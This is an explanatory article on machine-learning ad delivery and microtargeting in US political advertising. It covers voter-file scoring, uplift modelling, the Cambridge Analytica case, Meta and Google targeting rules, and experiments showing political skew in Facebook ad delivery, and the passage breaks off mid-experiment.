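# Machine-learning message optimisation and microtargeting in political advertising

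## What political microtargeting is and why it became a public issue

Political microtargeting is the practice of using personal data to choose a narrow group of voters and showing that group an advertisement that other voters do not see. Campaigns did this by post and telephone long before they did it online, but since the mid-2010s the term has mostly meant paid ads on Facebook, Instagram and Google. On those platforms the campaign shares the work with machine-learning systems, which predict from records of past behaviour how a given person will respond to an ad. Facebook has been the main seller. eMarketer's *Facebook Dominates 2019/2020 Political Ad Spending* put its share of US digital political ad revenue in that election cycle at 59.4%, or about $797 million. (Facebook's parent company, which also owns Instagram, took the name Meta in 2021.)

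Many definitions are wider than this one. In 2018 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, used "micro-targeting" to cover identifying people's interests through data analysis, writing personalised messages for them, predicting the effect of those messages and delivering them. Bennett and Lyon (2019) quote that definition in *Data-driven elections*. It describes an ambitious campaign well enough, but a campaign can do any one of these things without the others, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

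Tailoring means changing the content of a message to fit the person or group who receives it. A campaign can microtarget without tailoring, for example by sending its one standard video only to 20,000 lapsed donors. It can also tailor a message to a broad group, such as by running a Spanish version of the video for every Spanish speaker in Texas.

Testing ads is different from targeting them. A variant is one version of an ad, which differs from the others in text, image, format or button. An A/B test compares two variants by showing them to different groups. A campaign can test two headlines across a whole state and then show the better one to everybody, so that no voter gets an individually tailored message.

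In ad delivery, the platform chooses which people within the target audience see the ad. If a campaign asks for women over 50 in Ohio and its budget covers a tenth of them, the platform picks which tenth, and the campaign may not know whom it picked.

### The life of an ad

A Senate campaign seeking small donations first picks an audience for its ads. It can choose people by age and place, or it can build a custom audience from visitors to its website or from its own data, such as past donors' email addresses, which the platform matches to accounts. It can also ask for a lookalike audience, made up of users whom the platform's model rates as similar to the people on a list. Ads aimed at custom or lookalike audiences are called list-targeted ads. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta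 to record the political ads that volunteers saw in the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. Among the Facebook users whose feeds the researchers did not alter, list-targeted ads made up 62% of all political advertising.

Staff once had to make each variant of an ad by hand, which limited the number. By 2017, Facebook had a tool that could turn a single ad into as many as 6,250 combinations of title, picture or video, text, description and button (cited in *The digital commercialisation of US politics*, Chester and Montgomery, 2019).

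The campaign then sets a budget and an objective, the result it asks the platform to maximise, such as reach (the number of different people who see the ad), clicks or donations. It cannot choose votes, because the ballot is secret and the platform has no record from which its models could learn whose vote an ad changed. Instead, it has to choose something measurable that it hopes correlates with votes.

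Much political advertising seeks something other than a vote, such as a donation, so the gap between clicks and votes matters less for it. Allcott and colleagues used a model from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political ads, to sort presidential ads by the apparent purpose of their text. Of the presidential advertising that their Facebook control group saw, 46% asked for donations, 26% tried to persuade, 17% collected users' details and 5.5% sold merchandise. The ad-tracking firm AdImpact says that campaigns use Facebook and Google mainly to raise money early on and turn to persuasion and getting out the vote near the end. That may hold across all races, but in the 2020 presidential contest fundraising was still the most common purpose in the final six weeks.

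Before the ad runs, the platform reviews it against its rules. Since 2018 Facebook has also required people who buy political ads in the United States to confirm their identity and name who is paying, and it keeps a copy of each ad in a public archive, the Ad Library. Each time a user opens the feed, the platform runs an auction among the approved ads that could fill the next slot. The highest bid does not always win, because the platform also weighs how likely that user is to do what the advertiser wants.

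A win produces an impression, which is one showing of an ad to one user, and the same user can account for many impressions. In Allcott and colleagues' control group, the average Facebook user had 132 political impressions over the study period, from 72 different ads. The mean was 23 impressions a week, but half of the users had about nine or fewer, and the top 1% had 175 or more.

Advertisers compare prices by the cost per thousand impressions. Allcott and colleagues estimated it at $25.10 for the ads in their presidential sample. The figure is approximate because they used the midpoints of the price ranges given in the Ad Library. At that price, $10,000 buys roughly 400,000 impressions, enough to reach 100,000 people four times each or 400,000 people once.

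Finally, the platform reports the impressions, clicks, donations and cost for each variant. The campaign moves money towards the variants that do well by those measures, drops the others, and repeats the process.

### From direct mail to Cambridge Analytica

The basic data used for political microtargeting is older than the internet. American states keep registers of voters, which parties and data firms have long compiled into voter files. These files list each person's name and address, the elections they voted in and, in many states, their party registration, but not how they voted. A campaign could use such a file to mail one letter to a retired union member and another to the gun owner next door, and could add consumer data from commercial brokers to guess more precisely which voters belonged to which group.

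Some Californian campaigns were microtargeting voters by 1992. The method went national in 2004, when Karl Rove, George W. Bush's chief strategist, and the Republican National Committee used it in 18 states. Consultants sorted voters into segments with names like "Tax and Terrorism Moderates" and contacted each segment about its own issues. According to press accounts, the campaign reached 92% of eventual Bush voters in Iowa and 84% in Florida, up from 50% in both states four years earlier. These figures measure contact, not how many people changed their minds. The Democrats had comparable databases by the 2006 midterms.

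Barack Obama's campaigns of 2008 and 2012 brought the analysts in-house. Their data teams scored individual voters on how likely they were to support Obama and to turn out, and the campaigns used the scores to decide whom to contact. Much of the press coverage praised their ingenuity. Bennett and Lyon describe how veterans of the two campaigns sold voter analytics abroad, and how the Canadian Liberal Party came to use software from the Democrats' main supplier. They think the United States was unusually well suited to these methods because of its loose campaign finance rules, plentiful public data and weak privacy law.

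In 2016 attention moved to Facebook. Donald Trump spent about a third less than the $1 billion Mitt Romney had spent in 2012, and concentrated his paid digital advertising on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Political Digital Ad Spend Soars As Targeting Comes Of Age*. He won, and Facebook's ad system received some of the credit and blame. Chester and Montgomery, citing reporting by the journalists Joshua Green and Sasha Issenberg, describe messages aimed at racial minorities and women to discourage them from voting. Revelations about Russian use of social media during the campaign added to the unease.

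A scandal in March 2018 made microtargeting widely known. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, with its sister paper *The Observer*, reported that the British data firm Cambridge Analytica had taken data from over 50 million Facebook profiles and used it to target American voters by personality. The firm had boasted of holding some 5,000 pieces of data on the American electorate. Bennett and Lyon compare this boast with similar ones from other companies in the trade, and point out that firms often cite the size of a database in place of evidence that it has any effect. Cambridge Analytica's managers never proved their claims of influence. Two of the firm's clients in the 2016 Republican primaries, Ted Cruz and Ben Carson, lost to Trump, who became a client afterwards.

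Whether or not it was proven, the story set off a string of congressional hearings, and data protection authorities, most of which had paid little attention to elections, opened investigations. In late 2019 Twitter announced a ban on political ads and Google cut back the targeting it allowed, while Facebook kept its targeting and promised more transparency. In a 2020 Pew survey that Allcott and colleagues cite, more than three-quarters of Americans said it was unacceptable for the companies to use people's data to target political ads, and more than half wanted no political ads on social media at all.

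### The growth in spending

The growth in spending on digital ads is the other reason for the attention. According to commonly cited figures, which Allcott and colleagues repeat, digital ads rose from 2–3% of US political ad spending in 2016 to 18%, or $1.6 billion, in 2020. The 2020 figure is fairly solid. An analysis on the site of the Cook Political Report, an election newsletter, put spending on Facebook and Google alone at about $1.7 billion, which was 19% of a total of more than $9 billion and slightly more than cable television received.

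The 2016 figures are less certain. The research firm Borrell Associates, as reported by MediaPost, estimated that digital spending that year was $1.41 billion out of $9.8 billion, or about 14%. Another article from the Cook Political Report gives a 2016 total of only $2.31 billion across all media, less than a quarter of Borrell's, so the trackers were clearly not counting the same things. Digital advertising's share grew at least sixfold in four years on the lower figures, whereas on Borrell's it was already substantial by 2016 and grew modestly afterwards. Chester and Montgomery put digital spending for the 2018 midterms at $950 million, four times the 2014 level. This fits the lower figures better, because compared with Borrell's estimate it would mean that digital spending fell by about a third in two years.

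Spending records are too incomplete to settle the question. Researchers at Duke University point out that federal law does not require political organisations to report how advertising agencies and consultants spend money on their behalf. Organisations can also label a Facebook purchase largely as they choose, for example as "web ads" or just "ads". Facebook and Google only began publishing their own figures in 2018.

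Total political ad spending has kept rising since 2020, but the platforms' share has not. Greenwood (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion on the midterms, 8% more than in the 2024 presidential cycle. In August, AdImpact had projected that digital platforms would receive $1.6 billion, only 14% of the total it then expected, according to Keys (2026) in *Political ad spending reaches $6.1 billion as 2026 midterm cycle accelerates*. Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026) explains that this category includes Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X but excludes streaming television, for which AdImpact projected $2.7 billion. Katz (2026) found in *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion* that streaming has since overtaken cable as the second-largest destination for campaign money, behind broadcast television.

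This is not a retreat from targeting, because methods that once relied on direct mail, and then on Facebook, now work on television. As early as 2019, Chester and Montgomery described a company that let campaigns aim streaming ads at voters by party affiliation and voting history.

This spending does not show that the ads work. Bennett and Lyon, drawing on the communication scholar Jessica Baldwin-Philippi, note how hard it is to establish whether data analysis wins elections, and suggest that it may do more to mobilise supporters and donors than to persuade the undecided. The empirical question is whether targeting, testing and delivery change votes or turnout, and by how much. A second question, about democracy, is whether the practice harms public debate even if it changes few votes, for instance because a false claim that only a narrow group sees goes unanswered. Varoon Bashyakarla of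 the campaign group Tactical Tech regards the first question as a short-sighted distraction from the second. But the two are hard to separate, because an ad meant to keep people from voting does much less damage if they vote anyway.

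## How campaigns use data and models to select voters

Campaigns in the United States usually choose voters from the voter file. A national file became practical only after 2002, when the Help America Vote Act required every state to keep a single computerised list of its registered voters. Companies combine the state lists, update them as people move, and sell the combined file to campaigns with their own estimates of what each person is like.

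### The voter file and what campaigns add to it

Nickerson and Rogers (2014) describe these databases in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*. David Nickerson ran experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and Todd Rogers co-founded an institute that tests campaign methods for progressive groups. The official file lists each voter's name, address, voting record, date of birth and gender, and often a phone number, which may be 20 years out of date. It also shows whether people voted on the day, early or by absentee ballot. It does not show whom they voted for, so campaigns have to estimate that.

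Some of the data used to make predictions about voters is free. Analysts add census figures for a voter's neighbourhood, such as average income and education, and past election results for the voter's precinct. This data can mislead them about an individual, since plenty of Republicans live in Democratic precincts, but Nickerson and Rogers report that it tends to make the predictions more accurate overall.

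Campaigns also buy consumer data. In 2026, the vendor TargetSmart advertises in *Academic Data* a database of more than 200 million consumers with over 300 demographic and lifestyle fields. According to Nickerson and Rogers, the most useful thing campaigns bought was up-to-date phone numbers. They reported that data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases was expensive and available for very few people, and that most consumer variables did not improve a prediction once the analyst knew the person's past behaviour. For example, income adds little to a prediction of whether someone will vote if the campaign already has their voting record.

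The data campaigns buy is also often wrong. Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues (2018), in *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, gave five vendors the names and addresses of 3,985 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel and compared the vendors' records with the panellists' own answers. Each vendor found between 50% and 79% of the panellists. Only 22% of adults under 30 appeared in all five files, compared with 59% of those aged 65 or over, and people who had recently moved were especially hard to find. For the people the vendors found, education was missing or wrong in 48% of cases and household income in 63%, but race was right for 79% and party for about 67%. These figures are from 2016 and 2017, and vendors may have improved since.

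Campaigns get their best information from people who deal with them directly. Past donors are good prospects for another request, and someone who opens every email about taxes has shown an interest in the subject more reliably than any data broker's records could. In 2012 the Obama campaign had email addresses for 20 million supporters. Its Narwhal program merged the records of its online, fundraising and door-knocking teams, which campaigns had rarely managed to link before.

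Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had its own database, Project Alamo, which the San Antonio firm Giles-Parscale ran. It combined the campaign's records of supporters with data from the Republican National Committee, and grew as the campaign advertised. Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, said that once a person had given $5 through a Facebook ad, the campaign had their details and could ask for more money by email or phone without paying Facebook again.

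### Scores for support and turnout

A campaign uses all this data to calculate scores for each voter. A support score estimates how likely the person is to prefer the candidate, and a turnout score estimates how likely they are to vote.

Harvard's *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections* describes the usual procedure. An analytics firm surveys thousands of people on the voter file each week, asking whether they will vote and for whom. It trains a model to predict the answers from the respondents' records, then runs the model on everyone else in the file. If 70% of the surveyed women in their thirties in a certain kind of suburb support the candidate, a similar woman who wasn't surveyed will score about 70.

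A support score of 50 means that about half of the people with similar records support the candidate. It does not mean that the voter is undecided, since any one of these people may have made up their mind years ago. The scores are also better at identifying supporters than opponents, because a campaign sees who donates and volunteers for its own side but not for the other. Nickerson and Rogers found two to three times as many voters with scores of 99 or 100 as with scores of 0 or 1.

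Turnout is easier to predict because the voter file records past turnout. Campaigns once sorted people by how many of the last four general elections they had voted in. A model that uses the whole record, often more than 50 elections, explains about a third more of the variation in turnout. Igielnik and colleagues found that the vendors' turnout scores also improved a forecast. Among all registered voters in the Pew panel, Hillary Clinton led Trump by 7 points in 2016. Weighting by turnout scores cut the lead to between 3 and 5 points, closer to her 2-point win in the popular vote.

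In 2014 most campaign models were ordinary regressions, which an analyst had to adjust by hand for each state and race. Nickerson and Rogers expected machine-learning methods such as random forests to replace them. A random forest needs less adjustment. It averages many decision trees, each of which splits voters into groups using a random selection of the variables. By 2018 this kind of modelling had become fast and cheap. Chester and Montgomery cite the firm WPA Intelligence, which won an industry award for a system that produced up to 900 million voter scores a night.

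Producing more scores does not make them more accurate. A model with many candidate variables can overfit, meaning that it picks up chance patterns in its training data. Nickerson and Rogers give the example of an analyst who finds that people aged 37 to 43 lean Republican, but slightly older or younger people do not. Nothing explains such a pattern, and it will probably disappear in a new sample. Analysts guard against overfitting by testing each model on people whose data were not used to build it.

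Turnout and support scores changed whom campaigns contacted. Catalist, a data firm for progressive groups, mapped its clients' contacts with Ohio voters over three presidential elections. In 2004 most contacts went to likely Democrats, including many who were certain to vote and many who were almost certain not to. By 2008 the clients were concentrating on Democrats with low turnout scores and regular voters with middling support scores.

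### Why persuadability is harder to predict

Regular voters with middling support scores are often not open to persuasion, although Catalist's clients assumed they were. Neither the turnout score nor the support score measures persuadability, which is how a person would respond to an ad. To observe it directly, a campaign would need to see the same voter at the same moment both with and without the ad.

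Instead it has to run an experiment. The campaign picks some voters at random to receive a message, leaves others alone as a control group, and later surveys both. Because chance alone decided who got the message, any difference in support larger than random variation is the message's effect. That gives an average for everyone, and the next step, uplift modelling, estimates how the effect varies between kinds of voter. For a given voter:

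uplift = predicted chance of supporting the candidate if shown the ad − predicted chance if not shown it

The simplest version of uplift modelling, which *Uplift Regression* (2019) covers, trains one model on people who got the message and another on the control group. Both models then predict the support of every voter in the file, and subtracting the second prediction from the first gives the voter's uplift. A voter with a 54% chance of support with the ad and 51% without it has an uplift of 3 points. A voter with a 96% chance either way is a far more likely supporter but has an uplift of zero. Uplift can also be negative, and marketers label customers whom a message would drive away "do not disturb".

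Ads have small effects, so experiments need many people to detect them. Suppose an ad raises support from 50% to 52%, which Nickerson and Rogers put at the high end for an expensive campaign. The campaign needs about 10,000 survey answers in each of the treatment and control groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about four times as many to detect a 2-point difference between the ad's effect on men and its effect on women, and uplift models estimate differences between much smaller groups than men and women.

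Even an experiment with thousands of voters can be too small to show much about which kinds of voter respond to which campaign method. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a later analysis by Imai and Ratkovic of a 1998 turnout experiment in New Haven, Connecticut. They compared 69 ways of urging people to vote, including visits, phone calls and letters, using data on 14,774 voters in single-voter households. Because 5,269 of those voters were in the control group, each method had fewer than 140 people on average. Visits in person worked best, and the other methods had smaller effects or even reduced turnout.

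A campaign can survey people about a persuasive message within days, but it can't learn whether a message raised turnout until after the election, so a model built on turnout results can only help with the next one. Even a good uplift model doesn't show why some people respond more than others. If women respond more than men, the cause may be another difference between them, such as how much news they watch, and the pattern may not hold with a different ad.

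Campaigns still use these models. Eric Siegel, who founded the trade conference Predictive Analytics World, reports that Obama's 2012 campaign had three analysts working on persuasion modelling. One of them, Daniel Porter, called the modelling "extraordinarily valuable", though by then he had co-founded a firm in that business.

Nickerson and Rogers calculated how many votes good uplift scores could gain a campaign. They imagined a state with 8.5 million voters and a message that wins over 2% of the people it reaches. The most responsive fifth of voters react three times as strongly as average, and the least responsive fifth turn against the candidate. A campaign that can afford to contact only a fifth of the state gains 34,000 votes if it picks people at random and 102,000, three times as many, if it picks the most responsive. One that can contact four-fifths gains 136,000 at random and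 204,000 with the scores, which is only 50% more. Small campaigns therefore have the most to gain in proportion, although they are the least able to pay for analysts. Nickerson and Rogers chose generous numbers to find an upper limit, and real scores separate voters less cleanly.

### An example with three voters

Suppose a Senate campaign in a two-candidate race has scores for three voters. All the numbers here are invented.

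| Voter | Support score | Turnout score | Past donor | Ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 30 | No | Turnout |
| Ben | 50 | 90 | No | Persuasion, if uplift is positive |
| Carol | 98 | 97 | Yes | Donation |

If a turnout ad raises turnout by 2 percentage points and a persuasion ad raises support by 1 point, a campaign can compare the two ads by imagining 1,000 voters like each person it might target.

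Among 1,000 voters like Ana, the turnout ad brings 20 more people to the polls. Eighteen vote for the candidate and two for the opponent, so the candidate's lead grows by 16. The persuasion ad adds less to the lead because only 300 of these people vote. It switches three votes from the opponent to the candidate, and each switch adds two to the lead, for a total of six.

For people like Ben, by contrast, the persuasion ad helps the campaign more. The turnout ad brings out 20 more of them, but they split evenly, so the lead doesn't change. The persuasion ad switches nine votes among the 900 who turn out, which increases the lead by 18.

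Carol will almost certainly vote, and vote for the candidate, so neither ad can achieve much. But she has donated before and may do so again, so a donation ad is the best use of the impression.

Suppose an experiment shows that the persuasion ad lowers support by 1 point among people like Ben. Showing it to 1,000 of them would cut the candidate's lead by 18 votes, so the campaign should show Ben a different ad or none at all. Nickerson and Rogers note that such backlash is fairly common in field experiments on persuasion. Campaigns also normally avoid advertising to the opponent's firm supporters, except with any ads meant to deter them from voting.

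### From a list to an audience on the platform

The campaign now has lists of people like Ana, Ben and Carol, and needs to find them on Facebook. One way is to upload a list as a custom audience. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) reports that an advertiser could supply up to 15 kinds of personal data, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. Facebook matches the list to its accounts, but misses some voters. If Ben uses Facebook under a nickname, with an email address that the campaign does not have, Facebook may not find him.

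A campaign can also build a custom audience without knowing anyone's name by adding a piece of Meta's code, the pixel, to its website. Meta then works out which visitors have accounts. According to Meta's *Audiences Overview*, updated in June 2026, advertisers can also make audiences from people who used their app or interacted with their Facebook page or Instagram profile. They can also exclude an audience, for instance to avoid asking for money from people who have just donated.

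A lookalike audience is made up of users who resemble those in a custom audience, called the seed. Meta does not publish how its model measures resemblance, but *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments which found that lookalike audiences inherit the demographic and political leanings of the seed. This makes them more useful for fundraising than for persuasion, because people who resemble a candidate's donors may well donate, but most of them already support the candidate.

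The Vote Leave campaign in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership used both lookalike and custom audiences. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) told Parliament that Vote Leave gave personal data to AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, which used it to create lookalike audiences with Facebook's standard tools. AggregateIQ also built a custom audience from visitors to Vote Leave's website. The ICO added that the company's projects could divide voters by how persuadable they seemed.

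An advertiser with no data of its own could use Facebook's categories. In 2019 these included "Likely engagement with US political content (Conservative)" and a liberal equivalent. Facebook did not disclose how it assigned people to them. Ali and colleagues thought it probably used profile details, activity such as liking pages, the characteristics of a user's friends, and behaviour on other websites. These categories gave a small campaign a rough support score without a voter file or an analyst.

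Facebook has since withdrawn the explicitly political categories. Chen (2021) announced the removal of options that referred to political beliefs, social issues, causes, organisations and public figures in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*. But advertisers can use other interests as proxies for political views. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove Sensitive Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) reported that after Facebook removed the "Fox News Channel" option, the conservative satire site The Babylon Bee targeted an ad at people interested in the Fox presenter Jeanine Pirro.

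Sapiezynski and colleagues measured how often political advertisers targeted people by interests that skew by party or race before the 2022 midterms. They made custom audiences of people who shared a party or a race, checked how popular each Facebook interest was within them, and compared the results with the targeting data in the Ad Library. In the last five weeks of the campaign, more than 22,000 accounts ran political ads, and advertisers spent millions of dollars including or excluding people by interests with a strong partisan or racial skew. Advertisers could even use a mislabelled interest to reach or avoid Black voters. Facebook linked Black users with the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club*, probably because it had confused the film with a radio show of the same name.

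### What Meta and Google offer in 2026

Meta still gives American campaigns most of these tools. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, requires political advertisers to label their campaigns, but the label does not restrict their choice of audience. Employers and landlords cannot use lookalike audiences, pick a gender or target a postcode, but a Senate candidate can. Since September 2025 Meta has been blocking custom and lookalike audiences that suggest a health condition or financial status, such as "diabetes" or "high income", including those used by political advertisers.

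Meta also follows advertisers' targeting choices less strictly than it once did. *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*, by the Facebook advertising specialist Jon Loomer, explains that when an advertiser asks for results such as clicks or purchases, Meta treats the chosen interests as a suggestion and can also show the ad to other people. In late 2025 Meta extended this to lookalike audiences for more kinds of goal.

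Google allows much less targeting. Under its *Political content* policy, advertisers in the United States and Britain can target election ads only by age, gender, location and context (the subject of the page or video where the ad appears). They cannot target a radius around a place. Google's *Political content in personalized ads* also rules out customer match, its equivalent of uploading a list, and audiences built from an advertiser's own data. A campaign can still add up its voter scores by area and buy ads where the people it wants are most common, but it cannot target specific individuals.

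Neither company still sells political ads in the European Union. Meta stopped in October 2025 because of a new EU regulation on political advertising. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta complained that the regulation's limits on targeting and delivery would make ads less relevant and created too much legal uncertainty.

### Personality profiling and Cambridge Analytica

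Cambridge Analytica promised a personality profile of every American voter, a more ambitious product than support and turnout scores. The profiles came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, who had built a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife. About 300,000 people used the app, which combined a personality quiz with a record of the pages they had liked. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about a user's friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people.

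Kogan used the quiz answers to score quiz-takers' personality traits, and their likes to predict those scores. If quiz-takers who liked a certain band tended to be outgoing, for example, a model could raise its estimate of outgoingness for anyone else who liked the band. One like reveals little, but a model can combine hundreds of them to estimate the personalities of quiz-takers' friends who never saw the quiz.

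In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell the results to SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's parent company. SCL matched them to its voter database by name, date of birth and location, and then had profiles of about 30 million American voters. It used machine learning to produce further scores, including one for partisanship, and to group similar people as possible targets for ads.

The company claimed to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO, which reviewed 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, thought this was probably an exaggeration. Its incomplete inventory for September 2015 supports that view. The largest files covered 160 million people. The ICO gave per-person counts for some of the files about individuals, and someone who appeared in all of those would have had roughly 4,100 data points. About 3,000 of these came from a single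 set of consumer data, and only 10 came from personality inventories.

The ICO found that SCL's data scientists mostly used free, widely available software libraries, and it found no secret technology. The data scientists tried several standard types of model and kept whichever predicted best, as most in their field would. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged that they were likely much less accurate for anyone else, which is the usual result of overfitting. Some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their managers were telling the public. Even accurate profiles would have helped only if ads matched to personality persuade people better than ordinary ads.

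The ICO also concluded that the company had not taken part in the EU referendum campaign, apart from some early work on UK Independence Party membership data. Kogan's data could not have been used there because he gave SCL data only about American voters. The ICO suspected that US campaigns had used some of this data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine from the digital evidence which data, if any, had been used in a particular part of a campaign.

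## How the platform's models decide who sees an ad

The auction for each slot in a user's feed depends on predictions about the user as well as on money, so two campaigns that target the same audience with the same budget can reach very different viewers.

### The auction

Instagram, which shares Facebook's ad system, says that every ad in the auction receives a "total value score" and that the user sees the ad with the highest score. The score combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the ad's quality. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this particular user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website or install an app. Models assess the ad's quality and lower its rating if, for example, people hide it or it uses sensational language.

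Advertisers usually write the calculation as:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate converts an offer per click into an offer per impression. Suppose advertiser A bids $2 per click, and the model estimates a 2% chance that a user will click. The platform would have to show the ad to such users about 50 times to get one click, so the bid is worth 4 cents per impression. Advertiser B bids $3 per click, but the user has only a 1% chance of clicking B's ad, which makes the bid worth 3 cents. If the platform then adds a quality score of 0.5 to each, A wins by 4.5 to 3.5, although B offered more per click. B would have to bid more than $4 per click to win.

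These numbers are invented. Meta does not publish its scores, and it can make further adjustments that affect who wins and what they pay.

The same calculation makes some voters more expensive than others for a particular campaign to reach. If the model predicts that a liberal user has a 2% chance of clicking on a Democratic ad and a conservative has a 0.5% chance, a $2 bid is worth 4 cents in the auction for the liberal and 1 cent in the auction for the conservative. The campaign would have to bid $8 to compete as strongly for the conservative. This can happen without anyone at Meta deciding that Democratic ads should go to Democrats. Facebook explained the principle in its guidance to advertisers in 2019, saying that it subsidised relevant ads, which often cost less as a result.

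### What the models learn from

Meta estimates the action rate from records of people's past behaviour. According to Instagram, these records include activity on and off Meta's apps, including visits to the websites of advertisers that share data with the company. If people who watch fishing videos and follow a certain senator have tended to click on ads about gun rights, the model will predict a higher click rate among similar people for the next such ad.

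The models also get better at predicting who will respond to an ad while it runs, as people view it, hide it or click through to buy something. Early responses can therefore shape the later audience. If most of the first people to click are men over 60, the ad will probably go to more men over 60, even if the campaign wasn't trying to reach them in particular.

A new ad has no such record, so the models have to rely on its content and how people responded to similar ads. In August 2026 Meta wrote that information about content is especially helpful for new ads and for advertisers with little history. A model can therefore connect an ad for a well-known candidate with that candidate's supporters before anyone has seen the ad.

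The estimated action rate is a poor measure of persuasion because it does not account for what the person would have done without the ad. In this respect, it resembles a campaign's support score more than its uplift score. For example, if an undecided voter watches the whole video, changes their mind and scrolls on without clicking, a model trained on clicks would not count this as a success.

### How the objective and the budget change the audience

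The advertiser's choice of objective determines which action the system predicts. Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, says that an ad optimised for app installs goes to people who are more likely to install the app. A campaign that ran the same video with several objectives would reach different people each time. Choosing clicks would favour people who click on a lot of ads, and choosing donations would favour people who resemble past donors. Choosing reach would show the ad to as many people as the budget allowed, which favours those who are cheap to reach.

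The price also depends on the optimisation goal. In Meta's example, an advertiser promoting an app can offer about $10 for 1,000 daily unique views or $10 for a single install. Reach is the more natural goal for a campaign that wants undecided voters to see its ads.

Most of the bidding is automatic. An advertiser can set a maximum bid or a target cost, but Ali and colleagues point out that these are hard to choose well without knowing how the auction works, so it is natural to give Facebook a budget and let it do the bidding. Facebook tries to spend the whole budget on as many results as possible at the lowest cost. It does not publish how it divides the money between auctions.

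This makes it harder for a campaign to use its own voter scores. In the earlier example, Ana is a likely supporter who seldom votes, and Ben is a regular voter with a middling support score. If the campaign puts them in one audience and asks for clicks, the money will tend to go to whichever of them is cheaper to get a click from, even if the other's vote is worth more to the campaign. To control the split, the campaign has to put people like Ana and people like Ben in separate audiences and give each audience its own budget. Meta also offers to move budget between audiences automatically, which would undo the separation.

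### A test with real ads

In a study published in December 2019, Ali and colleagues examined how much the content of a political ad affects who sees it. They registered as political advertisers and spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads, most of them copies of ads by Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Trump and Sanders had already spent the most on Facebook among their parties' main candidates, so the extra ads were unlikely to affect the election.

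Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their party. To infer party, the researchers took voter records from North Carolina, which show party registration, and divided the state's television markets into two areas. They uploaded an audience of Democrats from the first area and Republicans from the second. If Facebook reported that someone in the first area had seen the ad, that person had to be a Democrat. They also built the reverse audience, with Republicans from the first area and Democrats from the second, so that differences between the areas would cancel out. Each list had between 54,000 and 70,000 names, and the researchers trimmed the lists until Facebook's estimates of daily users were about equal for the two parties.

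They then ran a Trump ad, a Sanders ad and a neutral ad encouraging people to vote. All three ran at the same time from the same account, targeted the same audiences, and had the same budget ($20 a day) and objective (website traffic). Registered Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad, 47% of those who saw the neutral ad and 39% of those who saw the Trump ad. Because the advertiser's choices were identical, the difference must have come from the ads and the pages they linked to.

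The researchers ran most of their other tests with the reach objective, because an ad optimised for clicks would probably go to people who like the candidate and are therefore more likely to click. They targeted equal numbers of people from Facebook's liberal and conservative categories. In the first of these tests, liberals made up over 60% of the people who saw the Sanders ad and 25% of those who saw the Trump ad. They repeated the test in several places, with ads about issues and ads for campaign merchandise, and found a political skew every time.

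The skew remained even though optimising for reach gives Facebook no direct reason to look for people who will click. Facebook has not explained why, but its system may favour ads it predicts a user will find relevant or be unlikely to hide, whatever objective the advertiser chooses.

### The price of reaching the other side

A campaign that wants to reach its opponent's supporters can simply target them. Ali and colleagues tested this with audiences of over 30,000 liberals and over 30,000 conservatives, mostly in Michigan and Wisconsin. They ran the ads for a week at $100 a day for each combination of ad and audience, and told Facebook to show each ad to a user no more than once. That gave the system an incentive to work through the whole audience instead of returning to the same people. The first day's results for the conservative audience were:

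| Ad | Conservatives reached | Price per thousand impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

The Sanders ad cost 40% more than the Trump ad to show to the same conservative audience on the same day. Among liberals, the Trump ad cost more. The neutral ad cost about the same for both groups, so conservatives were not more expensive to reach in general.

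After a week, the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad 17,964, about 18% fewer. Prices rose throughout, presumably because Facebook first showed the ads to the people who were cheapest to reach. Reaching the first 1,000 conservatives with the Sanders ad cost about $10, but once it had reached 10,000, reaching another 1,000 cost about $37.

Comparing prices on a given day understates the penalty for a political mismatch, because by then the ad that suits the audience is already being shown to people who are more expensive to reach. When the researchers compared the ads after each had reached the same number of users, the mismatched ad cost two to four times as much as the matching one. In a shorter version of the study, published in 2021, Ali and colleagues put the range at 2 to 3.5 times.

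### Ads that looked the same to users

Users' reactions could explain some of this. If conservatives hide a Sanders ad, or liberals share it, the system will detect that. To rule this out, the researchers made ads that looked identical to anyone who saw them. Each showed an American flag and a call to register to vote, and anyone who clicked went to the same government website.

Facebook automatically reads the page that an ad links to, so the researchers set up their server to recognise visits from Facebook's computers. The server sent those computers the code of Trump's campaign site for one copy of the ad and the code of Sanders's for another, but showed neither to users.

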